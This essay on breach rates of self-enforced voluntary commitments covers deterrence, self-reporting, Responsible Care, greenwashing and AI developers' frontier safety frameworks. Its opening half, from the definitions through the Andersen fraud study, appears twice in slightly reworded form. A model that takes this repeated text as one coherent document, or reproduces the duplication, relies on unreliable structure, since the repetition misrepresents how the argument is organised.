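# How often organisations break voluntary commitments that they enforce themselves

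## What counts as a breach, and why recorded rates mislead

A voluntary commitment is a public promise or code that an organisation adopts although no law requires it to. Examples include the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the climate targets that many companies set for themselves. Most such commitments are self-enforced, meaning that the organisation that made the promise, or an association of organisations that made the same promise, looks for violations and punishes them.

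The number of violations a body has confirmed is a poor guide to how often its members break their commitments. An association with forty confirmed cases may have worse members than an association with four, since poor performers sometimes join a scheme for the cover that membership gives them (economists call this adverse selection), or it may look harder for breaches. Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected the well-led units to make fewer. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. Her explanation, which she repeated at a 2019 meeting of the Association of American Medical Colleges, was that the better teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes.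 Eight units is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a ranking by recorded errors can be the opposite of what was expected, and that differences in the number of errors made need not be the reason.

AI developers now police themselves in a similar way. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what safeguards the results require. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could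 not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

These frameworks are no longer voluntary everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the field as voluntary but notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer still chooses much of the framework's content but is legally required to follow it.

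### Four jobs

"Self-regulation" can refer to several different activities. In *Markets, Self-Regulation, and Government Enforcement in the Protection of Personal Information*, a 1997 paper on privacy codes, the lawyer Peter Swire separated legislation (who writes the rule), enforcement (who brings a case) and adjudication (who decides it), and pointed out that an industry can do any one of these without the others. Many trade associations only write a code. For counting breaches, it helps to use a slightly finer division that separates detecting, judging and punishing, since a body may not confirm every violation it finds or punish every one it confirms.

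| Job | One company's own policy | Member-enforced regime | Scheme with outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The company | The members, through their association | The owner of the standard |
| Detecting breaches | Staff, internal reviews, sometimes a hired reviewer | Association staff, other members, self-reports | An outside inspector, whom the company often pays |
| Judging them | Company officers or the board | Members or their appointees | The certifier |
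| Punishing them | The company, on itself or its staff | The association, by fine, suspension or expulsion | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate |

The jobs of setting rules and handling suspected breaches are most concentrated when the commitment is a single company's own policy. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes and Anthropic has since replaced, employees could report suspected noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The same officer designed the policy, carried it out, and, with the chief executive, proposed changes for the board to approve. Anthropic also promised to commission a third-party audit about once a year. A third-party audit is a compliance check by someone outside the organisation, whoever pays for it. This one was to cover procedure, not the substance of safety decisions. OpenAI's framework lets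 any employee raise a concern, which the company then investigates. If it finds the concern justified, it takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action". At G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, a board of four company officers investigates reports of noncompliance, proposes updates to the framework, and refers serious cases to the company's executives.

In a member-enforced regime, the members write the rules and judge one another. American college sport works this way. Swire also cites state bar associations and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which could bring cases against their own members, decide them, and fine offenders or take away their right to practise. The judge and the accused are at least different organisations, though they may be competitors or friends. Lawyers have long been uneasy about this arrangement. An essay on FindLaw cites Harden and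 Lewis (1986) for the objection that a group which makes, interprets, judges and enforces its own rules violates the separation of powers.

Under outside certification, a third party is responsible for detecting and judging breaches, but the organisation still decides whether to join and often pays for it. None of the three arrangements guarantees that anyone looks for breaches. Swire illustrates how hard detection can be with a customer who gives every company a different middle initial, so that she can tell from her junk mail which one sold her name. He adds that this would probably fail, because a company could check her address against other records and restore the correct initial.

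### Breaches and things that resemble them

From here on, a breach means conduct that fails to meet a commitment as it was worded at the time. This deliberately narrow definition leaves out four similar cases, which critics and companies both tend to count as breaches or as compliance, whichever suits them. The Seoul commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, provide an example of each.

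A company that published its framework two months after the French summit broke the promise as worded, but it did publish. Counting it with companies that never published anything hides a difference most readers would care about, while excusing the delay makes the deadline meaningless. A sensible count records the lateness and the eventual delivery separately. Lateness is hard to establish at all when a promise has no date. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays a Politico report that three of four developers who had agreed in November 2023 to let a British government institute test models before release had yet to give that access by late April 2024. Whether they had broken the commitment depends on when, and for which models, they had agreed to give access.

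Disputed readings are more common, and they make breaches harder to count. The Seoul signatories promised to act on risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and adequacy is a matter of judgment. Google DeepMind's framework goes further and leaves that judgment with the developer. It lists security measures that would make the risk of a dangerous model acceptable, then adds the alternative "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". An outsider could hardly ever prove a breach of that clause without showing that the company made no assessment. The word "breach" can also mislead, because in the Seoul text it means that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The company breaks its promise only if it then fails to do what it said it would.

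Withdrawal means weakening or dropping a commitment, so that later conduct no longer breaks it. The Seoul signatories openly reserved the right to do this, saying that their approaches "may evolve" provided that they explain the changes in public, and all twelve frameworks on METR's list have some provision for updates. A company that deletes a testing requirement the day before it skips the test has committed no breach, but it would have if it had skipped the test first. The public may be equally exposed in both cases, so a low breach rate means little without a count of withdrawals. How a company makes the change also matters. Anthropic undertook in version 2.2 of its framework to update the public text before any change took effect and to log the differences, so a silent change would itself have been a breach.

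Failure to disclose can also be a breach. The signatories promised to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. If a developer releases a model without publishing test results, it may have skipped the tests, withheld the results without good reason, or withheld them under the exception. The first two are breaches of different promises and the third is not a breach, but outsiders can't tell from the missing results alone which one happened.

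The definition leaves open how serious a failure must be, and the measured rate can vary greatly with that choice. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The figure was 41% when they instead counted every company that misstated its accounts through more than a clerical error.

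### From true breaches to recorded ones

The true breach rate is the share of organisations, or of commitments, that are in fact in breach in a given period. The recorded breach rate is the share for which somebody detects a breach and the responsible body confirms it. The two are related by simple multiplication:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of detection × chance of confirmation

The chance of detection is the share of real breaches that come to light through an inspection, a complaint or a self-report (an organisation's own notice that it has broken a rule). The chance of confirmation is the share of detected breaches that the judging body upholds. Because each factor is conditional on the one before it, the equation holds whether or not detection and confirmation are independent.

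Now take three associations with 100 members each, and let every offender break one rule once.

| | Members in breach | Detected | Confirmed, of those detected | On record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association A | 30 | 20% | 50% | 3 |
| Association B | 6 | 100% | 50% | 3 |
| Association C | 10 | 80% | 75% | 6 |

A and B have the same number of recorded cases, though A's members break the rules five times as often. C has twice as many recorded cases as A, though its members commit only a third as many breaches. Trends mislead in the same way. If A doubled its detection rate to 40% while the number of members in breach fell from 30 to 20, its recorded cases would rise from three to four. A newspaper could then truthfully report that confirmed violations were up by a third in a year when fewer members broke the rules.

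The record alone shows only that the true rate is no lower than the recorded one. With three recorded cases, anywhere from three to all hundred members could be in breach. Even that minimum is certain only if the judges never find a compliant member in breach. If association B wrongly confirmed a breach against one in fifty of its 94 compliant members, it would add nearly two false cases to its three real ones. The record is also a skewed sample, because breaches that leave a paper trail or anger a rival are more likely to be recorded than quiet ones.

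Going further requires an estimate of the chance of detection from outside the record, and Dyck and colleagues found one. They used a shorter form of the same identity, in which the share of firms committing fraud equals the share that commit fraud and are caught, divided by the chance that a fraudulent firm is caught. That chance normally can't be observed. In late 2001, however, the collapse of the energy company Enron discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and new auditors, journalists and short-sellers began going through the books of Andersen's other clients. The study counted only frauds that had begun before this scrutiny, so fear of it could not have changed the firms' conduct. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that about three times as much fraud came to light at the former Andersen clients as at comparable firms.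 If the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud, ordinary scrutiny exposes a third of it. If the extra scrutiny missed some, ordinary scrutiny exposes less than a third, which makes the 10% for securities fraud a cautious estimate.

The inference assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent beforehand than other auditors' clients. Earlier accounting research supports that assumption, and the study tested it again on its own sample. The estimated detection rate of one third has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%, but it does not carry over to voluntary commitments. Securities fraud is illegal, a public agency pursues it, and class-action lawyers earn money by finding it. Breaches of a company's own policy don't attract that kind of scrutiny, so I expect detection to be lower there, but that is a guess and the Andersen study cannot settle it. Even securities fraud is hard to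 confirm. The cases ended in settlements, so strictly the study counted alleged fraud.

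## What counts as a breach, and why recorded rates mislead

A voluntary commitment is a public promise or code that an organisation adopts without being legally required to. Examples include the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the climate targets that many companies set for themselves. Many such commitments are self-enforced, which means that the organisation that made the promise, or an association of organisations that made the same promise, also looks for violations and punishes them.

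The number of violations a body has confirmed is a poor guide to how often its members break their commitments. An association with forty confirmed cases may have worse members than one with four, or it may look harder for violations. Poor performers do sometimes join a scheme for the cover that membership gives them, which economists call adverse selection. But a study of drug errors in eight hospital units suggests how openness about mistakes can also raise the count. Amy Edmondson, who ran the study, expected well-led units to make fewer errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. Her explanation, which she repeated at a 2019 meeting of AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, was that the better teams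 may have been more willing to talk about their mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the units with the most recorded errors may not be the ones that make the most errors.

AI developers now police themselves in a similar way. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and on the safeguards that the results require. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at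 all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

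These frameworks are no longer voluntary everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the field as voluntary but notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Each developer still chooses much of what goes into its framework but is legally required to follow it.

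### Four jobs

"Self-regulation" is a loose term. In *Markets, Self-Regulation, and Government Enforcement in the Protection of Personal Information*, a 1997 paper on privacy codes, the lawyer Peter Swire separated legislation (who writes the rule), enforcement (who brings a case) and adjudication (who decides it), and pointed out that an industry can do any one of these without the others. Many trade associations only write a code. For counting breaches, it helps to divide the work a little further and treat detecting, judging and punishing as separate jobs, because a body may not confirm every violation it finds or punish every one it confirms.

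| Job | One company's own policy | Member-enforced regime | Scheme with outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The company | The members, through their association | The owner of the standard |
| Detecting breaches | Staff, internal reviews, sometimes a hired reviewer | Association staff, other members, self-reports | An outside inspector, whom the company often pays |
| Judging them | Company officers or the board | Members or their appointees | The certifier |
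| Punishing them (the sanction) | The company, on itself or its staff | The association, by fine, suspension, expulsion or public naming | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate |

The jobs of setting rules and handling reported breaches are most concentrated when a policy belongs to a single company. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes and Anthropic has since replaced, employees who suspected noncompliance could report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The same officer was responsible for ensuring that the policy was well designed and carried out, and proposed changes to it with the chief executive for the board to approve. Anthropic also promised to commission a third-party audit, meaning a compliance check by someone outside the organisation, whoever pays, about once a year. This audit was to cover procedure, not the substance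 of safety decisions. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern; the company then investigates and, if it finds the concern justified, takes what it calls "appropriate and proportional corrective action". At G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, a board of four company officers investigates reports of noncompliance, proposes updates to the framework, and refers serious cases to executives.

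In a member-enforced regime, the members write the rules and judge one another. American college sport works this way. Swire's examples are state bar associations and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which could bring cases against their own members, decide them, and fine offenders or take away their right to practise. The judge and the accused are at least different parties, though they may be competitors, friends, or both. Lawyers have long been uneasy about this arrangement. An essay on FindLaw cites Harden and Lewis (1986) for the objection that a group violates the separation of powers when it makes, interprets, judges and enforces its own rules.

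Under outside certification, a third party detects and judges breaches, but the organisation still decides whether to join and often pays for the certification. Even then, someone has to be able to see the conduct. Swire illustrates how hard this can be with a customer who gives every company a different middle initial, so that when junk mail arrives she can tell which of them sold her name. He adds that the trick would probably fail, because a company could check her address against other records and correct the initial.

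### Breaches and things that resemble them

A breach is conduct that fails to meet a commitment as it was worded at the time. This definition is deliberately narrow, and any count needs to record several similar cases separately. The Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), show why.

A company that published its framework two months after the French summit missed the deadline, and so broke the promise as worded, but it did publish. Counting it with companies that never published hides a difference most readers would care about, while ignoring the delay makes the deadline meaningless, so it is more sensible to record the lateness and the eventual publication separately. Lateness is hard to establish when a promise has no date. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays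 a report by Politico that, of four developers who had agreed in November 2023 to let a British government institute test models before release, three had yet to give that access by late April 2024. Whether those three had broken their promise depends on when, and for which models, they had agreed to give access.

Disputed readings are a bigger obstacle to counting breaches. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and adequacy is a matter of judgment. Google DeepMind's framework lists security measures that would make the risk of a dangerous model acceptable, but it also lets the company accept the risk if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". An outsider could hardly ever prove a breach of that clause without showing that the company made no assessment. The word "breach" can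 also mislead, because the Seoul text uses it for a model crossing a risk threshold. A crossing breaks the company's promise only if the company then fails to do what it said it would.

Withdrawal means weakening or dropping a commitment, so that later conduct no longer breaks it. The Seoul signatories openly reserved the right to do this, stating that their approaches "may evolve" provided that they explain the changes in public, and all twelve frameworks on METR's list have some provision for updates. A company that skips a required test and deletes the requirement the next day has committed a breach, but it would not have done so if it had deleted the requirement first. The public may be equally exposed in both cases, so a low breach rate means little without a count of withdrawals. Anthropic undertook in version 2.2 to update the public text before any change took effect and to log the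 differences, so a silent change would itself have been a breach.

Failure to disclose is harder to classify. The signatories promised to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. When a developer releases a model without publishing test results, outsiders can't tell which of three things happened. The developer may have skipped tests it had promised to run, which breaks that promise. It may have run them and withheld the results without good reason, which breaks only the promise of transparency. Or it may have run them and withheld results that the exception covers, which breaks neither promise.

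The recorded rate can also depend heavily on how serious a failure must be before it counts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. When they instead counted every company that misstated its accounts through something worse than a clerical error, the figure was 41%.

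### From true breaches to recorded ones

The true breach rate is the share of organisations, or of commitments, that are in fact in breach in a given period. The recorded breach rate is the share for which somebody detects a breach and the responsible body confirms it. Simple multiplication connects the two:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of detection × chance of confirmation

The chance of detection is the share of real breaches that are discovered through an inspection, a complaint or a self-report (the organisation's own notice of a breach). The chance of confirmation is the share of detected breaches that the judging body upholds. The equation holds even if detection and confirmation are not independent, because the chance of confirmation is measured only among detected breaches.

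Now take three associations with 100 members each, and let every offender break one rule once.

| | Members in breach | Detected | Confirmed, of those detected | On record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association A | 30 | 20% | 50% | 3 |
| Association B | 6 | 100% | 50% | 3 |
| Association C | 10 | 80% | 75% | 6 |

A and B have the same number of confirmed cases, though five times as many of A's members break the rules. C has twice as many confirmed cases as A but a third as many members in breach. Trends mislead in the same way. If A doubled its detection rate to 40% while the number of members in breach fell by a third, from 30 to 20, its confirmed cases would still rise by a third, from three to four.

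The recorded rate alone gives only a minimum for the true rate. Three recorded cases among a hundred members could mean that anywhere from three to all hundred are in breach. Even that minimum is reliable only if the judges never find a compliant member in breach. If association B wrongly confirmed a breach against one in fifty of its 94 compliant members, it would add nearly two false cases to its three real ones.

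The record alone can't show the chance of detection, so Dyck and colleagues estimated it from outside evidence. They used a shorter form of the same identity: the share of firms committing fraud equals the share caught divided by the chance that a fraud is caught. Normally only the share caught can be observed. But in late 2001 the scandal at the energy company Enron discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and Andersen's other clients came under extra scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and short-sellers. They counted only frauds that had begun before this scrutiny, so fear of it could not have changed the firms' conduct. About three times as much fraud came to light at the former Andersen clients as at other firms, according to University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, ordinary scrutiny exposes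 about a third. If it missed some, ordinary scrutiny exposes even less, which makes the 10% for securities fraud a cautious estimate.

The inference assumes that Andersen's clients were previously no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients. Earlier accounting research supports that assumption, and the Andersen study tested it again on its own sample. The study's estimate that one third of frauds are detected has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This rate should not be applied to voluntary commitments, because securities fraud is illegal, a public agency pursues it, and class-action lawyers earn money by finding it. Usually no agency or lawyer is looking for broken promises in a company's own policy, so detection is probably lower there, though the study cannot show by how much. Breaches are hard to confirm even for securities fraud, which is closely policed. The fraud cases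 in the study were settled out of court, so strictly it counted alleged fraud.

### What to divide by

Suppose an association of 100 companies has 20 rules, and over five years 30 of the companies each commit two breaches, in different years, for a total of 60. Then 30% of the companies broke a rule at some point. The rate per company per year is 60 out of 500, or 12%. The rate per company, per year and per rule is 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%. All three figures are correct, but the association would probably publish the 0.6% in its annual report because it makes breaches look rarest.

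The right denominator depends on how often the promise falls due. The Seoul promise to publish a framework gave each signatory one occasion to keep it or break it, so a rate per company makes sense. A promise to test every new model falls due with each release, and there a rate per company is unfair to the busy ones. If q is the chance of a breach on any one occasion, the chance of keeping the promise on that occasion is 1−q, and the chance of keeping it on all of n independent occasions is (1−q)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

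1−(1−q)^n

If each release has a 5% chance of a breach, a developer that releases two models has about a 10% chance of at least one breach, while an equally careful developer that releases twenty has a 64% chance.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that breaches are independent. In the association above, each company had 100 occasions to commit a breach (20 rules over five years), with an average chance of 0.6% on each, so the formula predicts that 45% of companies would offend at least once. Only 30% did, because the companies that offended did so twice. Breaches that last for years cause a similar error. Dyck and colleagues estimate an annual fraud rate of 10% among large companies, from which the formula predicts that 65% would commit fraud at least once in ten years. But a fraud that lasts three years is counted in three annual figures, so the true share must be smaller.

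## Why organisations keep or break rules that no outsider enforces

The chances that a breach will be detected and confirmed affect how many breaches occur as well as how many are recorded, because an organisation that expects inspectors to find out has a reason to comply. In the standard account, *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but have more to gain or less to lose from an offence.

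Let G be what an organisation gains from a breach, p the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of confirmation, and f the penalty. The breach is then worth G − pf on average, and an organisation that looks only at the average complies when

p × f ≥ G

Suppose a chemical company would save $200,000 by skipping a safety review that its association requires. The association fines offenders $1 million, but it detects only 20% of breaches and confirms half of those. The chance of a fine is therefore 10% and the expected penalty is $100,000, so the company skips the review. If extra inspections raised detection to 50%, the chance of a fine would rise to 25% and the expected penalty to $250,000, and the company would carry out the review.

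The association could reach the same expected fine of $250,000 by leaving the chance of detection unchanged and raising the fine to $2.5 million. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment. In his model, that holds only for offenders who like taking risks. A cautious company would fear the less likely $2.5 million fine more than the more likely $1 million one.

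Inspectors weaken deterrence both when they miss breaches and when they wrongly penalise compliant companies. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) includes both kinds of error in its model. Suppose an association inspects a quarter of its members and fines a company $1 million when it finds a breach. Its inspectors miss one breach in five and wrongly find a breach at one in ten of the compliant companies they inspect. The expected fine is then $200,000 for an offender and $25,000 for a compliant company. Complying saves only $175,000, so a company that would gain $200,000 by skipping its review will skip it.

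A state can make up for rare inspections with very large penalties. A voluntary association has much less room to do so because, as Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, a company can escape punishment by leaving. If leaving would cost a company $600,000 in lost goodwill, it will leave rather than pay a larger fine. The association must then catch at least a third of breaches to deter a gain of $200,000, and it can't deter a gain of $700,000 even if it catches every breach. Fines don't deter a company that polices its own policy, because it would be paying them to itself. The penalty has to fall on its staff or come from customers, employees and regulators who learn of the breach.

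### When it pays to self-report

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender can pay a reduced penalty r for reporting the breach, or stay silent and risk the full penalty. It reports only if

r ≤ p × f

The discount for reporting must therefore be at least f(1−p), which grows as detection weakens. The figures below assume a full penalty of $1 million.

| Chance that a silent offender pays | Most it will pay for reporting | Discount needed |
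|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | 50% |
| 20% | $200,000 | 80% |
| 5% | $50,000 | 95% |
| 1% | $10,000 | 99% |

If an association halves the penalty for offenders who report themselves, only those who put their chance of punishment at 50% or more will report. In a hypothetical group of 100 offenders, 40 have left an obvious trail and face a 60% chance of punishment, while the other 60 face a 10% chance. The 40 report themselves and inspectors catch six of the rest, so the association records 46 breaches. If it then cuts its inspections and both chances halve, to 30% and 5%, nobody reports. Inspectors catch 12 of the first group and three of the second, so recorded breaches fall from 46 to 15 even though the number of offenders is the same.

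A larger discount for self-reporting would bring the reports back, but it can also encourage breaches. In the model, a company breaks the rule if its gain is at least as large as the smaller of two amounts: the penalty for self-reporting (r) and the expected penalty for staying silent (pf, the chance of detection times the fine). When p is 20%, charging self-reporters $200,000 leaves deterrence unchanged and reduces the number of inspections. If 30 of 100 members offend and report, the association needs to inspect only a fifth of the other 70, so it makes 14 inspections instead of 20. Charging self-reporters $100,000 instead would make the breach worthwhile for a company with $150,000 to gain, which would otherwise have complied. Where the chance of detection is close to zero, offenders will report only if the penalty for doing so is also close to zero.

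Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real offenders don't report themselves. The reduction in penalty may be too small, and they think it often is. Some offenders underestimate the risk of being caught or the penalty, or don't know they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Others know that, in their circumstances, they are unlikely to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell had mainly public law in mind but extend the reasoning to private arrangements, such as an employer who is more lenient with staff who admit to pilfering. For a voluntary commitment, the penalty for self-reporting, r, must also include any bad publicity that follows. An association that doesn't fine self-reporters may still receive few reports if it publishes their names.

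### What membership can hide

Membership of an association changes these incentives, because outsiders may treat a member better whether or not it keeps the rules. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied this problem in Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. Its codes contained over 100 management practices but set no level of emissions. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executive. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

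A scheme that no outsider enforces invites adverse selection. Suppose membership costs $50,000 a year, and activists leave members alone because they can't tell which ones pollute. Being left alone is worth $200,000 to a dirty company but only $20,000 to a clean one, which activists seldom trouble anyway, so only the dirty company joins.

The other danger is moral hazard, which means that companies make less effort after joining because they receive the benefits of membership either way. If the dirty company had been spending $300,000 a year on pollution control, partly to keep activists away, it can now spend less. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a member that has an accident can argue that it followed its industry's accepted practice and so was not negligent. Lenox adds that accepted practice may decline if many members cut back together.

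Adverse selection means that members already perform worse than other companies when they join, and moral hazard means that they improve more slowly afterwards, so a comparison at a single date can't separate the two. Both problems depend on outsiders being unable to measure each company's performance, which lets companies use membership to hide how poorly they perform.

### The case for control without formal penalties

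King and Lenox also describe the view of other scholars, many of them sociologists, who think that this account leaves out most of what associations do. An association can publish the names of members that lag behind, or embarrass them in private by comparing members' performance at a meeting of chief executives. The chemical association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year and considered reputation and shaming its most effective form of pressure. A code can also change what managers regard as their job. Responsible Care asked companies to look after a product throughout its life, whereas their responsibility had traditionally ended at the factory. Members can also teach one another how to meet the standard, which works best where meeting it saves them money.

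All of this fits within Becker's approach. Embarrassment adds to the penalty. Norms are part of his "portmanteau variable", which includes a person's willingness to break the law. Advice from peers makes complying easier, which reduces the gain from a breach.

The company in this example would save $200,000 by skipping the review and has a 10% chance of being fined $1 million, so its expected penalty is $100,000. If exposure would also cost it $500,000 in embarrassment, the expected penalty rises to $150,000. Its managers may also have come to believe in the code enough to give up $30,000 rather than break it, and another member may have shown them a cheaper way to run the review, which reduces the saving from skipping it to $175,000. The reasons to comply then add up to $180,000, so the company does the review even though the association has not raised the fine or the number of inspections.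 With these figures, the company would still skip the review if any one of the three changes were missing.

Shaming, like fines, deters an organisation only if it expects to be caught, so both fail when detection is unlikely. Norms and advice don't depend on detection in this way, which makes them more promising for commitments that nobody inspects. However, advice can't remove all the costs of keeping a commitment. A peer can show a company how to run a safety review cheaply but can't make up for the sales it loses by delaying a product until the review is finished.

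King and Lenox reasoned that informal control should have most effect on the worst performers, because they attract the most pressure from other members, have the most to learn, and have yet to make the easy improvements. But they also cite a 1995 study by Nash and Howard of 16 facilities, which found that Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had some environmental programme.

### Whether members will punish one another

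The strongest motive for members to police each other is a shared reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Lenox notes that the shares of other chemical companies also fell. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Legislators may not distinguish between them either, and may respond to a few bad performers by imposing rules on the whole industry. An industry that disciplines its own members may persuade legislators to hold off.

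Lenox gives examples of groups that enforced their own rules. In some New England lobstering communities, fishermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. The medieval Champagne fairs expelled traders who broke agreements, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised cheats. Modern companies have fewer options. They cannot legally destroy a competitor's property, and American antitrust law forbids them to boycott a competitor collectively. A fine imposed by an association of competitors is likely to raise antitrust concerns too. The chemical association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but one of its board members described its approach in practice as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

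Even where punishment is legal, each member would prefer that another member do it. Suppose that exposing an offender would save the industry $10 million in future regulation, and that bringing the complaint would cost a member $300,000. A company with 1% of the market would gain only $100,000 and leave the complaint to others, while a company with 10% would gain $1 million and have reason to go ahead alone. King and Lenox similarly argue that a company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it benefits from joining even if smaller companies contribute nothing.

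The people who judge violations may also be lenient. The chemical association's board consisted of executives from chemical companies, and Lenox observes that trade associations depend on the support of members who are free to leave. A director who votes to expel a competitor this year may be judged by the same colleagues next year. Economists often use reciprocity to explain how groups sustain punishment, but it can sustain leniency just as readily. This leniency is inferred from the directors' incentives, and neither King and Lenox nor Lenox alone measured how often it happens.

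A shared reputation can even discourage members from exposing a peer. If the public thinks all chemical companies are alike, a company that reveals a scandal at another also hurts itself. King and Lenox contrast this with a fishery, where overfishing harms fishermen whether or not anyone hears about it. Pollution harms the reputation of chemical companies only if the public finds out, so a trade association can serve its members by managing perceptions without reducing pollution.

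The American nuclear industry seems to have escaped many of these difficulties. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's conclusion that its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that an association may need penalties from "informed outsiders" such as the commission, who can see how each company performs and have no stake in protecting it.

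### How the threat of an audit can reduce disclosure

More outside scrutiny does not always produce more openness. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a firm with two projects, each of which is either an environmental success or a failure. The manager may or may not learn each result before the firm reports. He can leave a result out but can't lie about it. An activist investigates firms that announce one success and say nothing about the other project, and punishes any found to be hiding a failure. The activist does not punish firms that admit failures or publish nothing.

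A hypothetical manager knows that one of the firm's two projects succeeded and the other failed. A success adds $1 million to the firm's market value, a failure adds nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result. If selective disclosure carries no penalty, he announces the success and hides the failure. The table shows the expected value of a firm whose projects usually succeed, and of one whose projects usually fail, when the expected penalty for selective disclosure is $400,000.

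| What the firm discloses | Projects succeed 90% of the time | Projects succeed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Only the success | $1.50 million | $0.90 million |
| Nothing | $1.55 million | $0.35 million |

The weaker firm now publishes all its results, and the stronger one publishes none. Investors expected the stronger firm to succeed, so announcing a success raises its value only a little, while admitting a failure lowers it a lot. If it stays silent, they assume it probably hasn't learned its results yet. Investors already think badly of the weaker firm, so it needs the credit for its one success, even if getting that credit means admitting its failure too.

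If θ is the chance that the manager learns a result, more pressure pushes a firm towards silence when its success rate is above 1/(2−θ) and towards full disclosure when it is below. This threshold is 67% when θ is 50% and 91% when θ is 90%, so in the second case more pressure would push a firm that succeeds 90% of the time towards full disclosure. Good internal monitoring makes silence look suspicious, because investors assume that the manager knows the results. Managers in the model therefore have no incentive to install better monitoring, though Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that the model leaves out other benefits, such as help in complying with the law.

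The evidence they cite mainly supports the prediction that dirtier firms disclose more. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, for example, major oil companies doubled, on average, the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. A study of thousands of companies in 46 countries, which the researchers described on an LSE blog (2016), found that scrutiny from civil society was among the main influences on how selectively companies disclosed. This finding doesn't test the prediction that firms stay silent, because selective disclosure falls whether a firm publishes everything or nothing. Lyon had expected greenwashing to decline, and Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that its recent growth surprised him.

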